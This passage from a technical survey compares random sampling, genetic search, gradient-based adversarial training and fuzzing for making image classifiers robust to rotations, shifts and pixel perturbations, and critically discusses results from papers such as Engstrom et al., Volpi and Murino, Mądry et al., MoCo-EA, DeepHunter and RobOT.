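Random sampling is more likely to find a rare failure in training than in testing because training draws new variants in every epoch. Over 30 epochs, worst-of-10 tries 300 variants of each image, so if $q$ stayed at 1 per cent, it would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. But it would find one in only about one epoch in ten, and the network might lose what it had learned in between. A search with carry-over could stay near the failure once it had found it, so genetic search has the most to offer on rare failures, at least in principle. How much these failures matter depends on the use. If tilts and lighting vary at random, a failure on 1 per cent of variants causes an error about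 once in a hundred encounters, but the image still counts as an error in robust accuracy.

Increasing k soon brings little benefit. On average, the hardest of k random variants of an image has a higher loss than a share $k/(k+1)$ of all its variants. This share is 91 per cent for ten draws and 95 per cent for twenty, so doubling the draws moves the chosen variant up the loss ranking by only four percentage points. That gain matters only if the loss rises steeply near the top of the ranking.

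### Training on the worst of ten

Engstrom and colleagues then trained some networks on random variants and others on the worst of ten random variants, and tested both with the grid attack. They also tried a wider training range, with rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of about 13 per cent, but kept the test the same.

| Training | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
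| Standard | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |
| Random variants | 95.79 | 58.90 | 32.90 |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.32 | 69.17 | 52.76 |
| Random variants, wider range | 96.95 | 61.69 | 33.86 |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 97.88 | 71.15 | 50.23 |

Results on two datasets fit the claim that a little randomness produces most of the gain in robustness. On CIFAR-10, random augmentation raised robust accuracy by 56 points, and choosing the worst of ten variants added another 10. On handwritten digits, random variants produced almost all of the gain.

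The ImageNet results support random sampling less well. Random variants added only 1.5 points there, and worst-of-10 added about 20 more, so the choice of variant clearly mattered. The comparison may overstate the advantage of worst-of-10, though, because random augmentation also lowered the network's accuracy on unchanged images from 75.96 to 65.96 per cent, while worst-of-10 left it at 76.14. It is odd that easier variants did more harm than harder ones, which suggests that the training schedule didn't suit the randomly augmented network. A better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap.

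The gains also depend on how the software fills the empty corners of a rotated image. When Engstrom and colleagues trained with the usual black corners and tested with corners that mirror the picture, or vice versa, accuracy dropped significantly. Training on a random mix of the two roughly matched the better result for each type of corner.

Random sampling can also help after training. Engstrom and colleagues classified several random variants of each test image, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5 per cent, and took the most common answer. This raised the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network in the table from 71.15 to 81.52 per cent. With both methods together, robust accuracy on ImageNet reached 56 per cent. The vote needs no change to training, but every prediction takes several forward passes.

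Engstrom and colleagues expected that a more reliable way of finding the worst variant than taking the worst of ten random draws would improve the results further. Sensei's higher robust accuracy than worst-of-10 is consistent with that.

### Random search and evolution with one tuple for all images

Volpi and Murino (2019) directly compare random and genetic search in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*. Their genetic search keeps one population for all images, rather than one per image as Sensei does, and looks for the single combination of transformations that most hurts the model's performance across a whole sample.

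A tuple is an ordered list of three or five transformations, each with a strength from a fixed scale. The transformations change colour, brightness, contrast or sharpness, but not position. With 211 pairs of transformation and strength to choose from, there are about 9.4 million tuples of three. A tuple's fitness is the network's accuracy on a sample of images after the tuple is applied to each one, and the search looks for tuples that make this accuracy as low as possible. For handwritten digits, the sample had 1,000 images, so evaluating each tuple took 1,000 forward passes.

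Random search draws tuples and keeps the most damaging one. The genetic algorithm holds ten tuples and selects parents with probability inversely proportional to their accuracy, which favours the more damaging ones. Crossover cuts two parents at a random point, as in Sensei, but keeps both children. Mutation then replaces each transformation with a probability of 10 per cent.

Evolution did better than random sampling as an attack on standard digit networks. The worst of 10,000 random tuples left an average accuracy of 16.0 per cent, and evolution left 12.2 per cent. The evolution figure takes the best of six runs of 1,000 evaluations on each network, so it required about 6,000 evaluations, compared with 10,000 for random sampling. Single runs give better evidence of efficiency. After about 310 evaluations, evolution had on average passed a level of damage that only one random tuple in a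 thousand reached. Random search needs 1,000 draws on average to find such a tuple.

Training begins with an augmentation set that contains only the unchanged image. For handwritten digits it proceeds as follows:

1. Train for 10,000 updates, each time applying a random member of the augmentation set.
2. Search for the tuple that damages the current network most on 1,000 training images.
3. Add that tuple to the set, and repeat until the set has grown by 100 tuples.

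Unlike in Sensei, each search starts from new random tuples, with nothing carried over from the previous search. However, the augmentation set never drops a member, so the network keeps training on old weaknesses and is less likely to forget how to handle them. The drawback is that more and more updates go to tuples it already handles. During training, the two methods had almost equal budgets, with 100 evaluations per search for random search and 110 for evolution.

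The next table compares networks trained on original images, on random tuples, and on tuples found by each search. Each figure is the accuracy under the most damaging tuple the named attack found. CamVid is a collection of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, so accuracy there is the share of pixels labeled correctly.

| Data and attack | Original images | Random tuples | Random search | Evolution |
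|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, random search | 16.0 | 94.1 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Handwritten digits, evolution | 12.2 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, random search | 72.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-10, evolution | 56.5 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| CamVid, random search | 45.8 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| CamVid, evolution | 31.1 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.2 |

On handwritten digits, searching for tuples during training improved results by a few points, but the choice of search method made no difference. This is good evidence for random search on an easy task, but accuracy on unchanged digits was about 99 per cent, so neither method had much room to outperform the other.

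The CIFAR-10 experiment used tuples of five, which gives about 250 billion combinations. Under the evolved attack, evolution-trained networks reached 91.3 per cent and networks trained with random search reached 86.7 per cent. The second figure varied by 5.0 points across only three networks, so one weak run could explain much of the gap, though the evolution-trained networks were far more consistent, with a spread of 0.4 points. On CamVid the two searches tied, and plain random tuples were within about 1.5 points of both. The tie on digits therefore doesn't show that the two searches perform equally in general, but the one sizeable advantage for evolution is based on only three training runs.

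Evolution's advantage over random sampling seems to grow with the length of the tuple. Volpi and Murino also attacked a public face detector without training it. With tuples of three, 15,000 random draws lowered its accuracy from 87.8 to 78.9 per cent, while about 6,000 evaluations of evolution lowered it to 70.5 per cent. With tuples of five, random sampling lowered it to 51.6 per cent and evolution to 17.4 per cent. This fits the probability argument, because the most damaging tuples become a smaller share of all tuples as the length increases. But the detector tended to fail when facial features such as the nose had faded or disappeared, so some of evolution's extra success may come from pictures in which a face is no longer easy to recognise. It is doubtful that training on those pictures would help.

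### A penalty on differing predictions

So far the argument has been about how to find a hard variant. Fanny Yang, Zuowen Wang and Christina Heinze-Deml also changed what the network does with it, in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. They added a penalty for giving an image and its variant different predictions. In one version, training minimises

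$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_c p_c(x')\,\ln\frac{p_c(x')}{p_c(x)}$$

where $x'$ is the variant, $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one 90 per cent on the original and 60 per cent on the variant. Both answers are correct, but the penalty is still about 0.31 before weighting.

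The justification is a theorem about worst-case loss. All variants of an image share a label, and the worst prediction among them determines the loss. If the predictions differ, giving every variant the one that best suits the label would lower the loss, so a network that minimises it must predict the same for all of them. The proof assumes that the network can represent any function that is constant across each image's variants, and that the variants of different images don't overlap. A second theorem shows that, with unlimited data, predicting the same for all variants doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary images. In the experiments, accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images fell from about 92 to 91 per cent with worst-of-10 and the penalty. Accuracy rose slightly on photographs of house numbers, which are often tilted to begin with.

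Yang and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the variant on CIFAR-10, using the same ranges and 775-point grid as Engstrom and colleagues. Spatial PGD starts from a random angle and random shifts, then adjusts them in five gradient steps. With the penalty, worst-of-10 and spatial PGD search for the variant whose prediction differs most from the original's, instead of the one with the highest loss.

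| Choice of variant | Robust accuracy without penalty | Robust accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One random variant | 58.29 | 73.50 |
| Worst-of-10 | 71.17 | 77.34 |
| Spatial PGD | 69.74 | 78.89 |

A single random variant with the penalty did better than worst-of-10 without it. This may be the strongest result in favour of random sampling, because it takes no search. The penalty also cut the gain from going from one draw to ten by about 70 per cent, from 13 points to 4. With the penalty, increasing the draws from ten to twenty raised the result only from 77.34 to 77.52 per cent.

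Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by robust accuracy on the test images, which favours the penalised methods because the others had no weight to adjust. A wide range of values worked well, so tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 15 points, but it is a more serious concern for the 1.5-point gap between worst-of-10 and spatial PGD. Other versions of the penalty gave similar results, with best figures of 77.47 per cent for worst-of-10 and 78.93 per cent for spatial PGD. Both are well above the 71.15 per cent that Engstrom and colleagues reached by training alone, so that older figure understates what random variants can achieve.

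The success of spatial PGD in training is puzzling because it remained a poor attack. A network trained with it and without the penalty classified 89.87 per cent of images correctly under spatial PGD, but only 69.74 per cent under the grid search. Evidently, a search that misses most failures can still supply useful training variants. The gradient attack's failure is therefore a weaker argument against using gradients in training. The result also weakens an assumption behind genetic search, that getting closer to the true maximum will produce a more robust network.

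### Random and worst-case augmentation since 2025

Researchers still use random augmentation as a strong baseline. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) describes training on randomly sheared, scaled and rotated images as "hard to outperform". Researchers also use worst-of-k in training without labels. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) presents Hard View Pretraining, where a network learns to give similar outputs for different random views of one picture. The method draws several views, compares every pair and trains on the pair with the highest loss. Four views give six pairs, and the number of candidate pairs grows faster than the number of forward passes.

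A newer test gives qualified support to guided choice over random choice. *ActiveAugment* (Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) creates one variant of each image per type of transformation, at a random strength. It scores each variant by the network's uncertainty about it and by how far it moves the network's internal representation of the image, then trains the network on the original and the highest-scoring variant. On transformed test images, this gave a small but consistent improvement over RandAugment and TrivialAugment, two standard schemes that pick transformations at random. The advantage shrank as the number of labelled images grew, and was smaller for transformations not used in training.

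The experiments used only 1,000 images from each collection, 800 of them for training. The new method also had a loss term that pulls together the representations of images from the same class. The random schemes lacked this term, so the improvement can't be credited to the choice of variant alone. Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi's comparison of eight scoring rules and a random one within the method is more informative. On flipped digits, the best rules were almost perfect, while three others and the random rule lagged behind. Guidance can therefore help, but a poor scoring rule may be no better than random choice. Flipped digits are also an awkward test, because flipping can destroy the label in digit recognition, as the paper itself mentions.

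*Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) instead attributes the weakness of random augmentation to forgetting. The updates for very different transformations can pull the weights in conflicting directions and undo one another. Methods designed to prevent forgetting improved the results, though the aim was to handle unfamiliar kinds of data rather than a fixed set of variants. If forgetting also limits robust accuracy, a better search for hard variants would address the wrong problem, and it might be enough to keep random sampling and change how the network retains what it learned.

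For some transformations, a change of architecture can make the search unnecessary. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested ImageNet networks on all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the opposite one. The accuracy of XCiT-Small, an ordinary network, fell from 82.0 to 70.9 per cent. XCiT-Small is more accurate on unchanged images than the network Engstrom and colleagues used, but it still lost 11 points to shifts of less than 3 per cent of the image width, so the problem persists in newer networks. A version redesigned to respond in the same way wherever an object lies fell only from 81.8 to 81.3 per cent, without any search for hard shifts. Training it took 487 hours instead of 69, a larger increase than the roughly sixfold one that Engstrom and colleagues give for worst-of-10, and the redesign does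 not address rotations or changes of light.

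## The case for gradients

Ten random draws make a reasonable search when three numbers describe each variant, but they are nearly useless when all 3,072 values of a small colour image can change independently. Researchers developed gradient-based adversarial training for the second case, and its proponents argue that a search should use the gradient wherever one exists. A backward pass can compute the slope of the loss for every pixel, which shows how to change them all at once.

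### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues made PGD the usual method for the inner maximisation. Let $\delta_t$ be the change to the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ the step size and $r$ the most that any pixel value may change. Each step computes

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{[-r,\,r]}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves by $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then reduces any total change larger than the limit to the limit. For example, suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, the limit is 8 and the step is 2. If PGD has already raised a value by 7 and its slope is positive, the next step brings the total increase to 9, and the projection reduces it to 8.

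If the loss were linear in the pixel values, it would be highest with every pixel changed by +8 or −8, and the signs of the slopes would determine which change to make to each pixel in a single step. Real losses curve, so PGD takes several smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one.

Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify updating the weights on the variant that PGD found. If a single variant has the highest loss, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss on that variant, so a small step down this gradient also lowers the maximum. The theorem applies however the variant was found, so it supports Sensei's weight updates as well. But it applies only to the variant with the highest loss, which neither method is sure to find.

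PGD seems to get close to the hardest variant when it can change pixels. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points on each of several images, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers far above the rest. If one start does about as well as 100,000, a population of starting points adds little. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 95 per cent accurate on unchanged images but under 4 per cent accurate under PGD with a limit of 8. Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD to about 46 per cent and lowered accuracy on unchanged images to about 87 per cent.

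Accuracy has improved slowly since then. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74 per cent with the same limit, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of three gradient-based attacks and one random search. They estimate that with further scaling, accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, roughly where people do too, because some attacked images no longer match their labels even within this narrow limit.

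Networks that connect images with text are far more fragile. In *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) attacked one such network, CLIP, with 100 steps of PGD and a limit of only 1. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.1 to 1.6 per cent. With an earlier defence called FAP, which trains a few added inputs and leaves the network's weights unchanged, accuracy under the same attack was 22.9 per cent.

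### Why the number of dimensions matters

A search can estimate a gradient without a backward pass by measuring the loss once, then changing each value slightly in turn and measuring the loss again. This takes 3,073 forward passes for a CIFAR-10 image, 150,529 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and seven for a transformation vector with six entries. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so using one reduces the compute by a factor of about a thousand for the CIFAR-10 image but only about two for the vector.

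Random changes do even worse in high dimensions. Suppose the loss is nearly linear around the current image, with slopes $g_1,\ldots,g_d$. A gradient step that changes each pixel value by $\alpha$ raises the loss by $\alpha\sum|g_i|$. Randomly raising or lowering each value by $\alpha$ changes the loss by zero on average, with a standard deviation of $\alpha\sqrt{\sum g_i^2}$. If all the slopes are equally steep, the gradient step gains $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations, which is about 55 for 3,072 pixel values. The best of a million random patterns gains about 4.9. The gap narrows if a few pixels account for most of the slope, but it remains large unless they are very few.

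With three parameters there are only eight patterns of increases and decreases, and ten random draws include the best one 74 per cent of the time. This largely explains why random draws compete with gradients on rotations and shifts but not on pixels.

Genetic search can build on partial successes, but it still has to discover each useful direction by trial, and crossover gives only limited help. On a linear loss, a child that takes each pixel at random from one of two parents gains, on average, the mean of its parents' gains. Crossover only spreads the children around that mean, and selection then has to pick out the better ones.

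### Evolutionary attacks on pixels

GenAttack (Alzantot and colleagues, 2019) showed that a genetic algorithm can still fool networks by changing pixels, using only the networks' output probabilities. On CIFAR-10 it used over 2,500 times fewer forward passes than ZOO, an earlier attack that estimated the gradient by making small changes to individual pixels. This reduction matters to an attacker who can't run a backward pass, but someone training a network can always run one.

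*MoCo-EA* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that allow a rough comparison with PGD, all for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8. Its baseline is a genetic attack modelled on GenAttack, with a population of 30 and up to 1,000 generations. The paper's own attack, also called MoCo-EA, differs from the baseline only in its crossover.

| Attack | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image |
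|---|---|---|
| Genetic baseline | 12,329 | 0 |
| MoCo-EA | 628 | about 380 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 40 |

The baseline fooled the network on 93.3 per cent of the images and MoCo-EA on all of them. Kim and colleagues leave backward passes out of their count of queries, so the figure of 380 is their 225 per generation multiplied by the average of 1.7 generations. The success rates are all consistent with a sample of 30 images, so small differences between them mean little. Even so, the baseline needed about 300 times as many forward passes as PGD, or 100 times as much computation if a backward pass counts as two forward passes.

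MoCo-EA joins two parent perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ (a perturbation is a set of pixel changes) with a curve:

$$B(t)=(1-t)^2\,\delta_1+2t(1-t)\,\delta_c+t^2\,\delta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The control point $\delta_c$ determines how the curve bends. It starts halfway between the parents, and five gradient steps then move it to raise the loss at three points along the curve. The two children are the best points the attack finds, one on each half of the curve.

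MoCo-EA's speed seems to come mostly from its five gradient steps, since every attack under the pixel limit on ImageNet took exactly one round of crossover. Kim and colleagues explain the method differently. They found that when two perturbations both fool the network, a suitable curve between them almost always consists of perturbations that also fool it, whereas mixing their pixels at random may destroy the pattern that made them work. This can't be the main reason for the speed, because the algorithm stops as soon as any candidate fools the network, so no parent has succeeded by the time crossover begins. Giving each parent the same gradient steps without crossover would show how much the curve adds.

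Kim and colleagues also tested MoCo-EA on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 8,703 of the 10,000 unchanged test images correctly. PGD fooled it on 39.6 per cent of those, AutoAttack on 40.3 per cent and MoCo-EA on 40.5 per cent. AutoAttack and MoCo-EA differ by only about 17 images, and the network's robust accuracy was about 52 per cent under all three attacks. MoCo-EA had a larger lead on 100 ImageNet images, where it fooled a robust network on 47 and AutoAttack did so on 38.

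Population search has a clearer advantage when the gradient is unusable. Kim and colleagues rounded every pixel value to the nearest fifth of its range before the network processed the image. A small change to a pixel then usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. MoCo-EA fooled the network on 53.8 per cent of the images and PGD on 13.5 per cent. AutoAttack's 0.0 per cent is suspicious, because its random search doesn't use gradients and even PGD succeeded on some images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also demonstrated a simple way around rounding in 2018. Their attack computes the output with the rounding in place but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. Someone training their own network can do the same, so rounding alone doesn't justify a population search.

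Evolution can also find a single perturbation that works on many images. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, from 76.1 to 30.9 per cent after 64 generations. They didn't compare their method with PGD. Their fitness function tightens the limit on visible change in every generation, so they drop the usual rule that the best candidates carry over automatically, and old solutions have to qualify again under the new limit. Sensei discards its parents for a similar reason.

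### Reusing perturbations during training

Gradient-based training can also carry perturbations over from one update to the next. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi and colleagues (2019) noticed that one backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. Their method trains on the same small batch of images several times in a row. Each repetition uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and the next starts from the updated perturbation. With eight repetitions and correspondingly fewer epochs, their CIFAR-10 network reached about the same robust accuracy as one trained with seven-step PGD.

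The perturbation also carries over from one batch to the next. Because the new batch contains different images, the perturbation starts out little better than an arbitrary one, and the repetitions have to adapt it. Sensei avoids this problem by keeping a separate population for each image.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) kept a separate perturbation for each image. They first tested whether perturbations from one epoch still fool the network in later epochs, and found that they tend to. Their method therefore starts each search from the previous epoch's perturbation and adds as little as one gradient step, so that the steps add up to a long search over many epochs. They report up to 7.2 points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than earlier methods.

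Gao and colleagues never made this measurement for transformation vectors, where it would be just as useful. Zheng and colleagues' finding suggests that a network changes slowly enough between epochs for old results to remain useful. That finding doesn't automatically apply to rotations, because a gradient step can correct thousands of slightly wrong pixels, whereas Sensei must find a correction by mutation or crossover.

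Pixel perturbations, unlike vectors, also go out of date because ordinary training often crops or flips an image differently in each epoch, so the last epoch's perturbation no longer lines up with the image. Zheng and colleagues apply the same crop and flip to the stored perturbation. Unlike Sensei, their method also resets all perturbations from time to time, because very old ones were computed for a much earlier version of the network.

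Single-step searches can fail suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that accuracy under PGD can fall to almost zero within an epoch, while the network continues to do well on the single-step variants used in training. For example, if the loss along one direction is low at a change of 0, high at 4 and low again at 8, a single step of 8 passes over the peak, but PGD with steps of 2 reaches it.

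Wu and Liu (2024) address this by adding random noise to each image, accumulating the gradients of its variants over the course of training and using them to adjust the step size for that image. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) instead starts the single step from perturbations found in earlier batches or epochs, which also helped to prevent the collapse. A good starting point can make up for a short search, but the reused perturbations still need checking against a stronger attack, because the training loss does not show when the search has stopped working.

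### Can gradients handle rotations and shifts?

Restarting the gradient attack from several random angles makes it more likely to succeed on rotations, but random sampling can do about as well with much less computation. In the earlier example, a high peak is six degrees wide in a range of 60 degrees. If every start within a 15-degree stretch leads up to that peak, one run succeeds 25 per cent of the time and at least one of four runs succeeds 68 per cent of the time, about the same as ten random draws. Four runs of five steps take as much computation as 60 forward passes, while ten random draws take only ten.

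If the peak is narrow, however, gradients can do better than random draws. When the peak is only 0.6 degrees wide but the same 15-degree stretch leads up to it, 60 random draws find it 45 per cent of the time, while the four gradient runs still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Restarts are worth the computation when a long, steady slope leads to a rare failure. The rugged surfaces that Engstrom and colleagues plotted suggest that such slopes are uncommon for rotations.

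Smoothing is another possible repair. The attack follows the average slope over nearby angles rather than the slope at one angle, so small peaks no longer trap it. But averaging also flattens narrow high peaks, which are what a search for the worst variant needs to find. Each step requires several evaluations at random angles, so much of the work is random sampling, and it may be simpler to keep the hardest of those samples.

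AugMax (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by using gradients to blend transformed images. It applies several randomly chosen chains of transformations separately to an image, blends the results with the original, and takes gradient steps on the proportions of the blend to raise the loss. The proportions are continuous and the blended image changes smoothly with them, so the gradients are useful. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, AugMax improved accuracy by about 3 points over earlier methods. However, it still samples rotation angles at random, and a blend of several transformed pictures isn't a view that a tilted camera would produce.

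None of these repairs makes the gradient a reliable way to find the worst rotation. That unreliability may matter less in training, since Yang and colleagues got good results from spatial PGD even though it was a weak attack.

### Genetic algorithms combined with gradients

A search can use gradients to improve each candidate and a population to compare several of them. Dong and colleagues place such combinations under memetic computing, the general name for evolutionary search with a local improvement step. ER-APT, the method of Jia and colleagues, does this while training CLIP's added inputs. It holds nine perturbations for each image and repeats these steps:

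1. Move all nine by one PGD step.
2. Keep the three with the highest losses.
3. Make three more by adding random noise of up to a tenth of the limit to each survivor.
4. Make another three by taking weighted averages of two randomly chosen survivors.

After the last PGD step, the method trains on the three strongest perturbations instead of only the strongest one. It also adjusts the relative weight of the losses on unchanged and attacked images, depending on which loss is falling more slowly.

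Jia and colleagues trained on 16 images per class from each of 11 datasets and compared the results with FAP's. Average accuracy was 1.28 points higher on unchanged images and 1.61 points higher under 100 steps of PGD. In a harder test on classes absent from training, accuracy under attack rose from 21.86 to 26.29 per cent. Training took 1.42 to 1.68 times as long.

Under AutoAttack the average gain was larger, at 3.29 points, but it falls to about 2.2 points without one collection of human actions, where the gain was almost 14 points. The AutoAttack figures are also hard to reconcile with the others. FAP kept 41.87 per cent accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack but only 22.90 per cent under PGD, although AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger attack and the limit was the same. Either the settings differed in some other way or the table contains an error.

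It is doubtful how much the genetic part contributes. Jia and colleagues run ER-APT and FAP for two iterations each, but ER-APT moves nine perturbations in each iteration and FAP moves one. With two iterations, mutation and averaging happen only once, between the PGD steps. Each PGD step is also as large as the limit, so if a pixel's gradient keeps its sign, the second step takes that pixel to the limit, or within a tenth of it, with or without the mutation. Removing the evolutionary part lowered accuracy in their tests, but that also removed the extra starting points. PGD from nine random starts, with training on the best three, would be a fairer comparison.

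The theoretical argument for ER-APT has gaps too. Jia and colleagues assume that the average loss over the population is at most $\gamma$ and that the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between perturbations. They conclude that any perturbation within distance $\eta$ of a member has a loss below $\gamma+K\eta$. But a low average doesn't guarantee a low loss for every member. Nine losses can average 0.1 while one of them is 0.9, so the safe bound is $9\gamma+K\eta$. The bound is also uninformative unless $\eta$ is small, and nine perturbations can't lie close to every allowed perturbation of an image with more than 150,000 pixel values. Nine could cover a range of three-number transformation vectors much better.

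In TRG-ASO, PGD finds the perturbations, and the genetic algorithm only chooses PGD's settings for each phase of training. A weak attack may be enough early in training, and a stronger one may be necessary later. Evolution is better suited to choosing these settings than to searching over pixels, because there are only a few of them and at least one, the number of steps, is a whole number with no gradient to follow. Dong and colleagues describe the fitness as combining improvements on attacked and unchanged images. The method also uses past fitness values to decide when to stop training.

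A second network can choose these settings instead of evolution. *ASTrA*, a method for training without labels, uses such a network to select PGD's settings for each image and rewards it according to its effect on the main network's loss. The second network can therefore learn that similar images need similar attacks. TRG-ASO searches by training phase and has no comparable way to adapt to individual images.

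EMO-GAT, from 2021, selects from variants that several attacks have already produced. Each candidate in its population is a set of variants to include in training. Its genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, scores every candidate by accuracy under each of two attacks, with a penalty for lost accuracy on unchanged images. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. If three candidates score (60, 50), (55, 58) and (54, 49), the first two both dominate the third, so NSGA-II ranks it below them. Neither of the first two dominates the other, so NSGA-II can keep both, and the developer can choose between them later.

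*Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (2025) makes the same choice without evolution. Training on every attack each time takes more computation with each attack added, and picking attacks at random ignores how training against one can weaken the defence against another. The method treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. It tries the attacks and shifts training towards those that help most. With only a few attacks to choose from, a bandit method can keep a running estimate of how much each one helps, so an evolving population has less to contribute.

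## The case for fuzzing a finished model and retraining it

Sensei, worst-of-k and adversarial training all search for hard variants while the network trains. Software testers usually start with a program that its developers consider finished, look for inputs that make it fail, and send the failures back for repair. For a neural network, the repair is further training on the failing inputs with their correct labels.

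Developers can fuzz a finished model and retrain it without changing the training code. The search needs only the model and some labelled images, so it also works on a network that someone else trained. The failures are ordinary image files, so people can inspect them before retraining and discard any that no longer match their labels. Sensei, by contrast, makes new variants in every epoch, too many for anyone to check.

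Developers can also use a saved suite of failures to test several models. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *DeepHunter* that their fuzzer is useful for finding defects that arise in quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on a smaller device. If the original network passes a test and the quantised copy fails it, quantisation caused the error.

A test suite is no longer a good test of a model that has trained on it. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that a failed test of an ordinary program reveals a bug and, after the repair, shows whether the bug is gone. A failed test of a neural network only reveals the bug, because the retrained network may have memorised the failures without handling similar images any better. Measuring the improvement therefore requires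 a separate set of variants. Even before retraining, a suite built from one model's failures is biased against that model when comparing it with others, since it gets every variant wrong and an equally good model would get some right.

### DeepHunter and its forerunner

In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) credit Odena and colleagues' TensorFuzz with pioneering coverage-guided fuzzing for neural networks. TensorFuzz looks mainly for implementation errors, such as calculations that return an invalid number for some inputs. It records the activations each input produces in a chosen layer and keeps the input if those activations are far from all earlier ones.

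DeepHunter, which first appeared in *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), looks for wrong classifications and follows the greybox loop closely. It starts with a queue of labelled images and handles them in batches, because a network can process many images at once. It mutates the images with geometric transformations, such as rotation, and changes to pixel values, such as adjusting brightness or adding blur.

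DeepHunter mutates images that it has already mutated, so it limits the changes to keep the images recognisable. It applies at most one geometric transformation along any chain of mutations. Pixel changes can accumulate, but only if they affect a few pixels by any amount or many pixels by a little. With limits of 2 per cent of the pixels and 20 per cent of the brightness range, for example, a mutation could turn 15 of a digit image's 784 pixels from black to white, or change all 784 by up to 51 units out of 255.

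After each mutation, DeepHunter runs the network on the new image. If the network misclassifies the image, the fuzzer saves it as a failure. If the network classifies it correctly and the image raises coverage, the fuzzer adds it to the queue. DeepHunter supports six coverage criteria, including plain neuron coverage. A finer one, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into k sections. If a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 3 and k is 3, an image that makes it output 0.4 covers one section, and a later image that makes it output 2.7 raises coverage by covering another. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range, here below 0 or above 3.

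DeepHunter also has to decide which seed to mutate next. If it has already mutated seed $s$ a total of $g(s)$ times, it accepts the seed with probability

$$P(s)=\begin{cases}1-g(s)/\gamma & \text{if } g(s)<(1-p_{\min})\,\gamma\\ p_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\gamma=20$ and $p_{\min}=0.1$, a new seed has probability 1, a seed with ten mutations has 0.5, and the probability never drops below 0.1. TensorFuzz instead draws from the five newest seeds and one random seed from the whole queue, so only about one draw in six, or some 2,500 in a run of 15,000, can reach an older seed.

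Vekariya and colleagues compared rules for choosing which starting image to mutate. On average, fuzzing found failures from 7 per cent of the starting images with TensorFuzz's rule and 65 per cent with DeepHunter's. Their own rule, which stops choosing an image after about 100 mutations, raised this to 78 per cent. They note that early work on fuzzers mostly treated failures as the end product and gave little evidence that retraining on them helps.

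### RobOT and the choice of failures by loss

Retraining a network on its failures doesn't always make it more robust, whereas fixing a bug normally improves a program. The *RobOT* fuzzer (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore chooses failures by how much retraining on them is likely to help. It adds them to the training data, retrains the network and repeats until accuracy under attack reaches a required level or the budget runs out. It creates variants by making small changes to pixels rather than by rotating images.

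The simplest measure is the loss of a test case, which Wang, Chen and colleagues call zero-order loss. Its drawback is that some images produce high losses much more easily than others, so a ranking by loss could fill the suite with variants of a few images. Their preferred measure, first-order loss, estimates how far a test case is from the highest loss near its own seed. For a seed $x_0$, a test case $x'$ and the set $\mathcal{X}$ of allowed variants, it is

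$$c(x')=\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\ \langle x-x',\ \nabla L(x')\rangle$$

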